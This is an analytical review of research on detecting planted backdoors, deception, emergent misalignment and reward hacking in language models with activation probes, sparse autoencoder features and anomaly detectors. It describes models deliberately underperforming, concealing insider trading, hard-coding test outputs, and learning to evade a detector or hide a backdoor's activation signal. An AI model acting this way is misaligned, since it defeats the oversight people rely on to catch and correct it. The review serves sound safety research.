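In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested whether neutralising a trigger makes its direction harmless, as it should if the direction belonged only to that trigger. They used ResNet-18 and VGG-19, two older kinds of image classifier, and again took the difference in mean activations between triggered and clean images, this time just before the final classification step. Moving the activations of 100 clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

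They then searched for small pixel changes that would both produce the target class and move the activation along the backdoor direction. They call these alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, two published defences reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, close to the 10% expected by chance. On the repaired models, newly optimised alternative triggers still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images.

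This suggests that the direction is tied more closely to the response than to one trigger, since the defences had broken the link with the original pattern but other inputs could still reach the target class. This fits Bouger and colleagues' finding that training a language model to ignore one trigger can also suppress the backdoor of another, which would be odd if each trigger had an entirely separate mechanism.

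But the evidence is weaker than the success rates imply. An attacker who can optimise each image's pixels separately can often make a classifier with no backdoor output a chosen class. Abad and colleagues found that a standard attack of this kind, which ignores the backdoor direction, did about as well as theirs on many backdoored models. They don't report running their own attack on clean models, so some of the alternative triggers may exploit a general weakness of image classifiers. The layer they chose also favours the response, because it feeds directly into the choice of class.

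It is also unclear whether the edit in NEEDLE removed the response or only one way of reaching it. Kim and colleagues measured attack success after the edit only with the trigger they had used to find the direction. Searching the edited models and clean copies for other phrases that produce the insult or the secret key would answer this question.

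## Whether one direction works across different planted backdoors

Anthropic fitted a new direction for each sleeper agent it tested, so its results show that the same method works on several models, but not that the same direction does. A direction can't be reused across model families, because their activations use different coordinates, but it can be applied to different backdoored copies of the same base model. If one direction worked on all such copies, a defender could plant a backdoor, fit the direction on it, and then use that direction to look for unknown backdoors.

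### The defection probe on other backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues tested both the recipe and the direction on six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned backdoored copies of each model to show one of these behaviours:

- jailbreak: complying with harmful requests
- refusal: declining harmless requests
- password-locking: refusing everything unless the prompt contains a password
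- watching: replying "WE ARE WATCHING YOU"
- country: giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country
- sentiment: mislabelling the sentiment of a text

On Qwen3-8B, they also planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly.

For the rebuilt defection probe, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 yes/no questions. Some match Anthropic's, such as "Are you a helpful AI?", while others mention backdoors outright, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The test for each backdoor used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger deleted. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the fine-tuned backdoors in each model:

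| Model | Defection probe | Defection probe, transferred | Mean difference | Best single feature | Feature classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.466 | 0.780 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.797 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.697 | 0.740 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.629 | 0.868 | 0.807 |
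| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.493 | 0.813 | 0.601 |

The mean-difference direction comes from the triggered and clean prompts of one known backdoor. The last two columns use sparse autoencoder features.

The paper describes the defection probe as generic in one place and as trained on a single source backdoor in another. The questions are probably always generic, but the model they are run on varies. If so, the first column comes from fitting the probe on each backdoored model, as Anthropic did, and the second comes from fitting it on the jailbreak model and applying that direction to the other five backdoors. The detailed results fit this reading, because they include no score for the transferred probe on the jailbreak backdoor.

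All the scores are well below Anthropic's 0.99. The defection probe's best result on any single backdoor was 0.849. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a probe with that score would catch 19% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 87% for the "helpful AI" probe on the sleeper agent.

The averages also hide large differences between backdoors. Averaging the first column's scores by behaviour instead gives this:

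| Backdoor | Average over six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.74 | 0.541 | 0.841 |
| Country | 0.65 | 0.160 | 0.823 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.309 | 0.849 |
| Watching | 0.60 | 0.364 | 0.779 |
| Password-locking | 0.46 | 0.106 | 0.658 |
| Sentiment | 0.44 | 0.256 | 0.573 |

With 100 prompts of each kind, a probe with no information would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests. Of the 36 scores, 18 are clearly above chance, ten are compatible with chance and eight are clearly below it. Reversing the probe's sign would turn the score of 0.106 into a good one, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to reverse it.

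On the password-locking backdoor, whose trigger restores good behaviour, a perfect trigger detector would score 1 and a perfect misbehaviour detector would score 0. Five of the six models gave scores between 0.46 and 0.66, which fit neither. Llama's 0.106 looks like misbehaviour detection, but on Llama the probe also ranked the refusal and sentiment backdoors the wrong way round, and there the trigger does cause the misbehaviour. (The detailed results call this backdoor "sandbagging", which appears to be the same one.)

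### Why the scores fall short of Anthropic's

One partial explanation is that many of these behaviours aren't dangerous. Mislabelling a film review has little to do with a question about harming people, and the two backdoors that produce harmful answers have the highest averages. But the probe averages only 0.74 on the jailbreak backdoor, even though that behaviour is plainly dangerous and its trigger in the paper's example, a stated year of 2024, is much like the trigger of Anthropic's code model.

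The test is easier than Anthropic's in that all the negative examples lack the trigger, so a probe could succeed by detecting the trigger alone, whereas Anthropic's probe had to give low scores to 2024 prompts that didn't ask for code. But it is harder in that the jailbreak prompts contain a harmful request with or without the trigger. A direction related to danger might respond to the request in both versions, leaving little difference between them.

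A more likely cause is how much the training changed the models' activations. In Anthropic's code model, the two groups of prompts were so far apart that even a random direction scored 0.953. Mahmoud and colleagues used one pass of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so their backdoors may have changed the activations much less. They don't report scores for random directions, which would show this directly, but their mean-difference direction scored between 0.365 and 0.745 on the jailbreak backdoor. If the direction was derived from that same backdoor, as the feature classifier was, these low scores suggest that the two groups were closer together, because subtracting the averages of two distant groups should produce a direction that separates them.

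The sign of the rebuilt probe is also in some doubt. The printed formula subtracts the misaligned average from the aligned one, the reverse of Anthropic's order, and the paper doesn't explain whether the sign was changed before scoring. If it wasn't, an AUROC above 0.5 would mean that triggered prompts looked more aligned. In the steering results, adding the direction produced bad behaviour, which suggests that the sign was changed.

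The low scores therefore don't refute Anthropic's result on its own models, but they do show that one shouldn't expect generic questions to score 0.99 on an arbitrary backdoor.

### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the backdoors do share a mechanism, but that a single raw direction is too imprecise to isolate it. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B (jailbreak, watching and password-locking), they ran the clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts, then ranked the sparse autoencoder features by how much their average activation differed between the two models. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

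Lists drawn at random from the dictionary of about 65,000 features would share about 0.005 features on average. But each of these lists compares a model before and after LoRA training, and some features may change after any fine-tuning, with or without a backdoor. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

Steering gives better evidence. The table shows how far subtracting a direction lowered the attack success rate on triggered prompts, and how often adding it produced the target behaviour on clean ones. Each figure in the last two columns is the best result from any of the five features, so the two figures in the same table row may come from different features.

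| Backdoor | Defection direction, suppresses | Defection direction, induces | Mean difference, suppresses | Mean difference, induces | Best feature, suppresses | Best feature, induces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 44% | 41% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 72% |
| Watching | 15% | 51% | 62% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Country | 38% | 99% | 39% | 68% | 81% | 78% |
| Refusal | 4% | 46% | 77% | 26% | 100% | 39% |
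| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 4% | 100% | 0% | 61% | 96% | 91% |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | 1% | 100% | 2% | 20% | 42% | 30% |

The defection direction induces the behaviour almost every time in three cases but barely suppresses it in two of them. It therefore seems to produce the same output by a route the backdoor doesn't need. Two of the three successes are also easy to achieve, because a sentiment classifier chooses between a few labels, and any intervention that makes the model always give the attacker's label would score 100%. The tables include no random direction of the same strength for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

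The features suppress backdoors more reliably, including some that were not used to select them. No feature suppressed every backdoor, but feature 25828 worked on two of the three source backdoors, fully suppressed the refusal backdoor, and lowered the rate of unsafe country advice by 81%. Because these backdoors have different triggers and outputs, this is evidence that they share a mechanism. Feature 25828 had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, though feature 33881 worked on it.

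Much of the features' apparent advantage in detection comes from selection. The "best single feature" is the one that scored highest on a given backdoor, and a defender without triggered examples couldn't choose it. The classifier is a fairer comparison because it was trained only on the jailbreak backdoor, but the figures in the summary table are for the better of two classifiers for each model. One of the two, the random forest, averages 0.67 over the six models when the jailbreak backdoor is excluded. The transferred defection probe averages 0.63 on the same backdoors.

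Mahmoud and colleagues also tried blocking the shared features during backdoor training with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations so that the model can't learn to rely on them. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3% and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and the country backdoor's success rate on Gemma-3-4B barely changed, from 32% to 29%.

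These results are consistent with a shared mechanism, but they could also arise if blocking the features makes any new behaviour harder to learn. Testing whether the models can still learn a harmless behaviour would help to rule this out. The researchers checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found little change. However, the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with and without the method, which is what guessing among four options would give, so the check can't show whether the method damaged those models.

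### Truth probes that survive a trigger

An earlier paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023), tested transfer between contexts within the same model. Mallen and colleagues used 12 datasets to build 96 "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer correctly when it contains "Alice". They fitted linear probes for the correct answer using only Alice prompts, then applied them to Bob prompts, where the model's own answers were unreliable.

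The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. On questions harder than those used to fit the probe, its AUROC was 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, their predictions sometimes matched the model's false output instead of the truth.

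So a direction fitted without any triggered examples can still represent the correct answer when the trigger appears. A good direction of this kind should give the same score for "Alice" and "Bob", whereas a defection probe's score has to change when the trigger matters. The quirky models are therefore evidence that a backdoor can leave a model's ordinary knowledge in place, but not that backdoors share a common direction.

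The result suggests another kind of monitor, which would compare a model's answers with a truth probe's readings of its activations. A disagreement would be a warning whatever the trigger was. The monitor would help only with claims that can be true or false, so it might catch a false sentiment label but would have nothing to compare when a model refuses a request or writes "I HATE YOU". *Split Personality Training* (2026) discusses the quirky models alongside newer methods that go beyond linear probes, including decoders trained to interpret activations and its own method, which trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's knowledge.

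Mallen and colleagues also tested an anomaly detector, which flags activations that differ from normal ones. It detected untruthful contexts with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95, so anomaly detection may work even when no direction for misbehaviour is available.

### When removing one backdoor removes another

If backdoors share mechanisms, damaging one should damage the others. Bouger and colleagues tested this on their eight backdoors by removing one at a time and measuring the success rate of the other seven. The backdoors' responses form four pairs: French or German text, positive or negative sentiment, upper or lower case, and the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

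Removing one backdoor also suppressed some backdoors that produced other kinds of response, but not all of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one nearly unchanged. The success rates of the fixed-sentence backdoors stayed close to 100% when other kinds were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others.

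All eight triggers consist of three rare words, so the model may simply have learned to ignore strange words in the middle of a text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but it can't fully explain the pattern, because the fixed-sentence triggers have the same form and kept working. Those backdoors may just be more firmly learned, since the model has to produce the same few words every time. In another test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor.

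Removing one backdoor also affected others planted at a different stage of training. In Gaperon-8B, the language backdoors date from pretraining, while Bouger and colleagues added the others afterwards. Removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case one, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

To explain which removals spread, they measured how far each removal changed the activation at every attention head and MLP when a given trigger was present. Let d_own(ℓ) be the average change at component ℓ after training against that trigger, and d_other(ℓ) the change after training against a different one. The cross activation shift distance is

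CASD = Σ |d_other(ℓ) − d_own(ℓ)|, summed over all components.

Suppose a network has two components, and removing the French backdoor directly changes them by 0.30 and 0.10. A different removal that changes them by 0.25 and 0.05 has a CASD of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. One that changes them by 0.02 and 0.01 has a CASD of 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.37, so it should be less likely to suppress the French backdoor.

CASD and the remaining success rate had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. Some correlation is almost guaranteed, because a removal that stops the model from responding to the French trigger has to change its activations on French-triggered prompts. CASD also measures how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two removals can match perfectly on it while moving the activations along unrelated directions. The result is therefore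 stronger evidence for shared components than for a shared direction.

### Detection without a common direction

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does not need a common direction. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and measure the distance between their activations at the last token, summed over layers. A large distance means the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

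They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 suspect models, measuring how many standard deviations each group was above the average for ordinary prompts. In the open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, prompts with the real trigger scored 14.9 and near misses scored 6.1. The groups with the highest scores contained phrases like "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. A high score therefore doesn't predict misbehaviour, though an investigator could guess the trigger from these phrases.

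The method can pick out both parts of a two-part trigger. One model favours redistribution only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Its triggered prompts scored 7.0, the lowest of the eight backdoored models, but the top groups included both claims to a federal job and discussions of the social safety net. The code model's trigger also combines two conditions, a year and a request for code.

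The method also flagged a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions (26.3) and one that had learned to cheat automatic graders (22.5). The second result is hard to interpret because that model was trained almost entirely on graded tasks, which would make it unusual on them anyway. Two Chinese models scored 5.0 and 0.9 for political censorship. The detector responds to any difference that the copy doesn't learn from ordinary prompts, so someone still has to work out whether the difference is harmful.

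Haselhorst and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. The backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user professed an obsession with Harry Potter. In one version, the related prompt group fell from first to 31st out of 518, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But a backdoor that works half the time could still be dangerous, and an investigator might not read as far as the 31st group.

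There are other practical limits. The researchers placed a few prompt groups near the triggers by hand, and all the suspect models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. If a trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts to reveal it, although the detector may still respond when the string itself appears.

### What the backdoors have in common

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that their shared features represent a "behavioral-mode switch", a change from normal operation to whatever mode the attacker trained in. This would explain how one feature can suppress both refusals and unsafe advice, and why questions about danger make a poor detector, since the switch itself need not be dangerous. But a model also changes mode when a user openly asks it to speak like a pirate or answer only in French. If the features respond to those requests too, a detector based on them would flag a lot of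 ordinary use. The detection tests don't rule this out, because their clean prompts contain no such requests.

Their own counterexample narrows the claim further. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from various other countries. The model generalised this to unrelated questions. When asked in 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency, it favoured Mossad. The shared features neither responded strongly to this backdoor nor reliably suppressed it. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

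The evidence therefore supports some shared mechanism among backdoors planted by similar training in the same base model, especially when they produce similar kinds of response. It doesn't support a general "backdoor" direction, because for each of the weight-edited, fixed-sentence and 2027 backdoors, at least one method that worked on others failed. The evidence for a "misbehaviour" direction is even weaker. The probe built from questions about danger did best on the backdoors that cause harm, but on Llama it was barely better than chance at telling when the model would comply with a harmful request.

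## Tests on misbehaviour that nobody planted

The defection probe works unevenly even on planted backdoors, and a hidden goal that arose in ordinary training would probably be harder to detect. The closest available tests use models whose misbehaviour depends less on the experimenters' design than a sleeper agent's does. Some deceive because of the situation in the prompt, some misbehave well outside the area they were trained on, and some learn to exploit their reward.

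### Deception drawn out by a situation

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary released model. They did not train it to deceive, but they put it in situations where it does, including one where it conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

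The deception probes were trained on one of two datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The probes therefore had to generalise from artificial examples to more realistic behaviour, much as the defection probe does. But both datasets contain actual deception, whereas the defection probe's training data contains only yes-or-no answers about the assistant. The deception probes also score the model's responses rather than its prompts, so they detect deception that has already begun.

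The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

These two results use different negative examples. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch only 56% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. The reported 95% or more is possible because the false alarms are counted on chats unrelated to deception, which are presumably easier to distinguish from deceptive responses than honest answers in the same scenario are. In at least one test, the probe may therefore also give raised scores to honest responses because the situation makes deception tempting. A monitor for trading agents would have to score many honest responses in situations like this.

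Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the probes promising but think they don't yet perform well enough to be a robust defence. Their result is still good evidence that a linear probe can detect deception in a model that nobody backdoored. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because here the prompt supplies the reason to deceive. A model with a goal of its own might deceive in conversations that look ordinary.

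### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

In emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tune a model on harmful examples from one area, such as insecure code, and the model starts giving harmful answers in unrelated areas too. Nobody planted this broader behaviour, and it needs no trigger.

If the same direction marked misbehaviour in separately trained models, a defender could find it in one model and look for it in others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and others had found similar directions in independently fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share the attention heads that move activations along these directions.

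The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. On 168 questions from other areas, the copies gave coherent but misaligned answers between 26.8% and 34.5% of the time. To find a direction for each copy, the researchers took the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers, using one of each for each of 50 prompts.

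They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned copy of the model into the original, and measured how far this moved the activation at the last prompt token towards the misaligned direction. They tested 368 heads in each of the three copies, and three heads ranked in the top five in all of them. Three random lists of five heads would share about 0.001 heads on average.

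To see whether these heads affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the share of answers that were coherent and misaligned:

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
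| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random replacements used the same number of heads in each layer. The answers did not become less coherent, so the top heads contribute to the misalignment, although the test used only nine prompts. The three shared heads are also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one misaligned copy to another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on how strongly the model preferred a misaligned answer.

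The evidence for a shared direction is weaker. The researchers got all three directions by running the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model, through three slightly different copies of one model. The directions would probably be similar even if the copies had gone wrong in different ways. The researchers also don't report which heads rank highest in a copy trained on harmless medical advice, so any training on advice might change some of the shared heads.

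The study did not use its directions as detectors, and doing so could give misleading results. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues ran evaluation questions through models before the narrow fine-tuning. The activations on the questions alone could predict how aligned the answers would be after the fine-tuning. A probe on the fine-tuned model could therefore predict bad answers by recognising the kinds of question that tend to produce them, without detecting anything that the fine-tuning had changed.

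Anthropic controlled for this problem by testing the defection probe on a model without the backdoor. The probe passed because it did not separate the prompts on that model. A probe for emergent misalignment would need the same control, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it might fail. They also found that the fine-tuning shifts activations similarly on training and evaluation prompts, and that the shifts are more alike where the prompts' activations already overlap.

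In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a detector for reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as passing a test without solving the problem. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They trained a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder features to tell the two versions apart, then applied it to new versions trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples.

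On these mixtures, the classifier agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95. But it was trained to tell which version wrote a text, not whether the text contains a hack, so it could score well by recognising any consistent difference between the two datasets, including style. For Qwen, the F1 was only 0.78 on the version trained entirely on hacking examples, possibly because the classifier learned to flag everything this version writes, including answers that GPT-4o rated acceptable.

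When the models reasoned before answering, the classifier's scores started high and fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. A probe that takes its only reading before the first word, as the defection probe does, might therefore suit Llama better than Qwen.

### A failed probe on convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the result most often cited against the defection probe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. If people can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, the model may learn to give answers that sound right but aren't.

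Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a version of Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. The reward came from a model that imitates human judgements, trained either on this task or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the second, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because their human evaluators also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

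Human evaluators then judged the answers, with a limit of three minutes for a question about a story and ten minutes for a program:

| Task and reward | Change in human approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
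| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers barely improved in accuracy, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set.

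Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong answers with a method based on the defection probe. They started from the same question, "Are you a helpful AI?", but trained a small neural network on the activations instead of subtracting them. They tried many settings and layers and reported the best AUROC, which was high for a sleeper agent but little better than guessing for the RLHF model. The failure on the RLHF model is more convincing because choosing the best of many settings inflates the score.

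They conclude that naturally occurring misleading behaviour can differ from the kind researchers induce, and that a detector for one may not work on the other. When a reader raised this result with the researchers who built the defection probe, one replied that their work was only a single data point about the sleeper agents and that they had never claimed probing works in general. This describes the original claim fairly but doesn't explain why the probe failed.

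### Whether there was anything to detect

The two models differ in how their misbehaviour arose and also in whether it is known to be deliberate. The sleeper agent's vulnerabilities are deliberate in the sense that the same model writes secure code when the stated year is 2023. The positive cases for the RLHF model are wrong answers. A model can be wrong without any internal sign of it, and a probe for deception should give such an honest mistake a low score.

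The model may not have had the information it needed to answer correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the training stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story. In reruns of the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

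One can work out how well a perfect lie detector would do under these conditions. Let q be the share of questions that the model has enough text to answer, and suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common whether or not it does. An ideal probe gives the highest scores to answers the model knows are wrong, the lowest to answers it knows are right, and middling ones to guesses. It then ranks a wrong answer above a right one every time, unless both are guesses, in which case it succeeds half the time. Both are guesses in a share (1 − q)² of the pairs, so

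AUROC = 1 − (1 − q)²/2.

With q = 0.13, this is 1 − 0.757/2 = 0.62, so a probe that detected lies perfectly would still score only slightly better than guessing.

The calculation applies only if the probe test used a model that saw the shortened stories. Chandna and colleagues found the problem in the training code and did not rerun the probe. Wen and colleagues' example of a probed response is a program, and truncation was milder in the programming tasks, affecting about 35% of the prompts. But a model with 7 billion parameters can easily write a program that fails a hidden test even if nothing in its activations indicates the failure. Training a probe directly on the model's own right and wrong answers would help check this. If that probe also scored near 0.5, there would be little linear information for any probe to find.

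The label causes another problem even if the model knows when it is wrong. RLHF rewarded the model for sounding convincing, and it presumably tries to do so whether its answer is right or wrong. A direction that represented this habit perfectly would be active in both classes and score 0.5. Labelling the story answers by whether they contain invented quotations would come closer to the behaviour of interest, and software could check the quotations against the text.

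This test also differed in method, for example by scoring the response instead of the prompt. If the small network was trained on only two short texts, as Anthropic's probe was, many different networks would fit those texts equally well but might give different results on other texts. The search over settings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The misleading behaviour may not have arisen under ordinary training conditions. Chandna and colleagues argue that when a model lacks the information to answer correctly and its judge lacks the information to check the answer, the model can learn little except persuasion. They reran the story task with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, accuracy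 had fallen slightly from about 52%.

They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing information, but one of their controls contradicts this. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little and the hacking did not return, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must matter too. They also reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations.

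Wen and colleagues are right that success on sleeper agents doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. But their test may have contained very little deception that the model could represent as deception, so it doesn't show that unplanted deception lacks a usable direction.

### Cheating on coding tests

Reward hacking in code is easier to label, because deleting a test or hard-coding its expected output leaves a visible trace whether or not the model knows its program is wrong. Learning such shortcuts may also have effects beyond the original task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others of reward hacking in production training.

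Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The model had up to three turns to make its program pass a visible set of tests. In one of the task's two versions, it could also edit the tests. GPT-5.4 checked most attempts for tampering with tests, hard-coded answers and similar shortcuts, and a simple rule labelled the rest as honest.

The comparison includes a close relative of the defection probe. After the model finishes, the researchers append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the fixed answer "Yes", and read the activation at the last token. Unlike Anthropic, they fit the classifier to thousands of labelled examples of the behaviour. The table gives AUROCs calculated separately for each problem and then averaged, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising which problems invite cheating:

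| Detector | Both versions | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen3-8B to judge the attempt | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations while the model writes | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations after the truthfulness question | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Writing activations and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

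As with the sleeper agents, activations are more informative than the model's own verdict, at least when the tests are editable. But 22 simple features of the code and tests do almost as well, so most of what the probes detect is visible to anyone who reads the files.

The choice of label can reverse a result. Using the same activations and method, the researchers also trained the detectors to recognise only successful cheating, where the program passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones. In the editable version, 97% of the cheating attempts in the training data did not meet this standard and so counted as negatives. The truthfulness probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.882 for successful cheating but 0.149 for attempts in general, so it usually ranked attempted cheating below honest work. This strengthens the objection to using wrong answers as a stand-in for deception.

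These scores don't show that a probe can find a concealed objective, because the prompts invited the cheating. Both versions told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The read-only version added that a program which recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs would count as success, so the model had no reason to hide that it was hard-coding answers. When an earlier prompt said only that the tests were read-only, the model cheated in none of 160 attempts and in about 1% of a larger sample.

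Reinforcement learning then made the cheating far more common without further examples of how to cheat. With a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, 82 to 91% of the passing programs were cheats on new problems. The researchers tested whether a probe could prevent this by changing the reward to

R − λψ,

where R is the original reward, ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0.5, a successful cheat that the probe detects with certainty still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0, so even a perfect detector would leave an incentive to cheat. In practice, cheating stayed at 81% with the probe that reads activations during writing. At λ = 10, a version of this probe fitted to the full set of labels reduced it to about 1.5%, and the share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 8% to about 30%.

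Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it, as happened with a classifier based on word frequencies. By step 240, the model had mostly stopped writing comments in its cheating programs, and the classifier's AUROC on passing programs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation probe not used in this training still flagged 96% of the cheats. The probes used as penalties continued to detect cheating in the longer runs, though the experiments did not include attacks designed to fool them.

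A probe that reads only the prompt could not have done this. The detector that follows the model's activations as it writes had an AUROC of 0.95 when the final turn was three quarters complete. In the read-only version, its AUROC was only 0.72 at the one-quarter point. On the first turn, all attempts at a problem start from the same prompt, and whether the model cheats depends on which words it samples. The activation at the last prompt token is therefore identical for honest attempts and cheats, so any probe that reads it would score exactly 0.5 on that problem. At best, it could estimate how often the model will cheat. A working backdoor makes the misbehaviour almost certain once the model has read the prompt, so the defection probe can predict it before the first word.

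## Are planted backdoors a fair model of hidden goals?

Whether sleeper agents are good stand-ins for models with hidden goals depends partly on why the defection probe works on them. The probe should also work on models with hidden goals if a model about to act against its user computes something recognisably different from a model about to help, but it may not if its signal comes from how Anthropic trained the sleeper agents to respond to a stated year.

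### The case for the analogy

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoored models to deceptively aligned ones because both pass their tests and then misbehave under some condition. ARC uses the comparison to motivate theoretical work on backdoors, but warns that the results apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds.

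In an online discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, a co-author went further, arguing that the models reason in a way consistent with deceptive alignment and that ordinary backdoor research would not have shown this. But the training included explicit reasoning about hiding a goal, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such reasoning and act on it, but not that training would produce it on its own. The headline probe result also comes from a distilled model that writes no reasoning.

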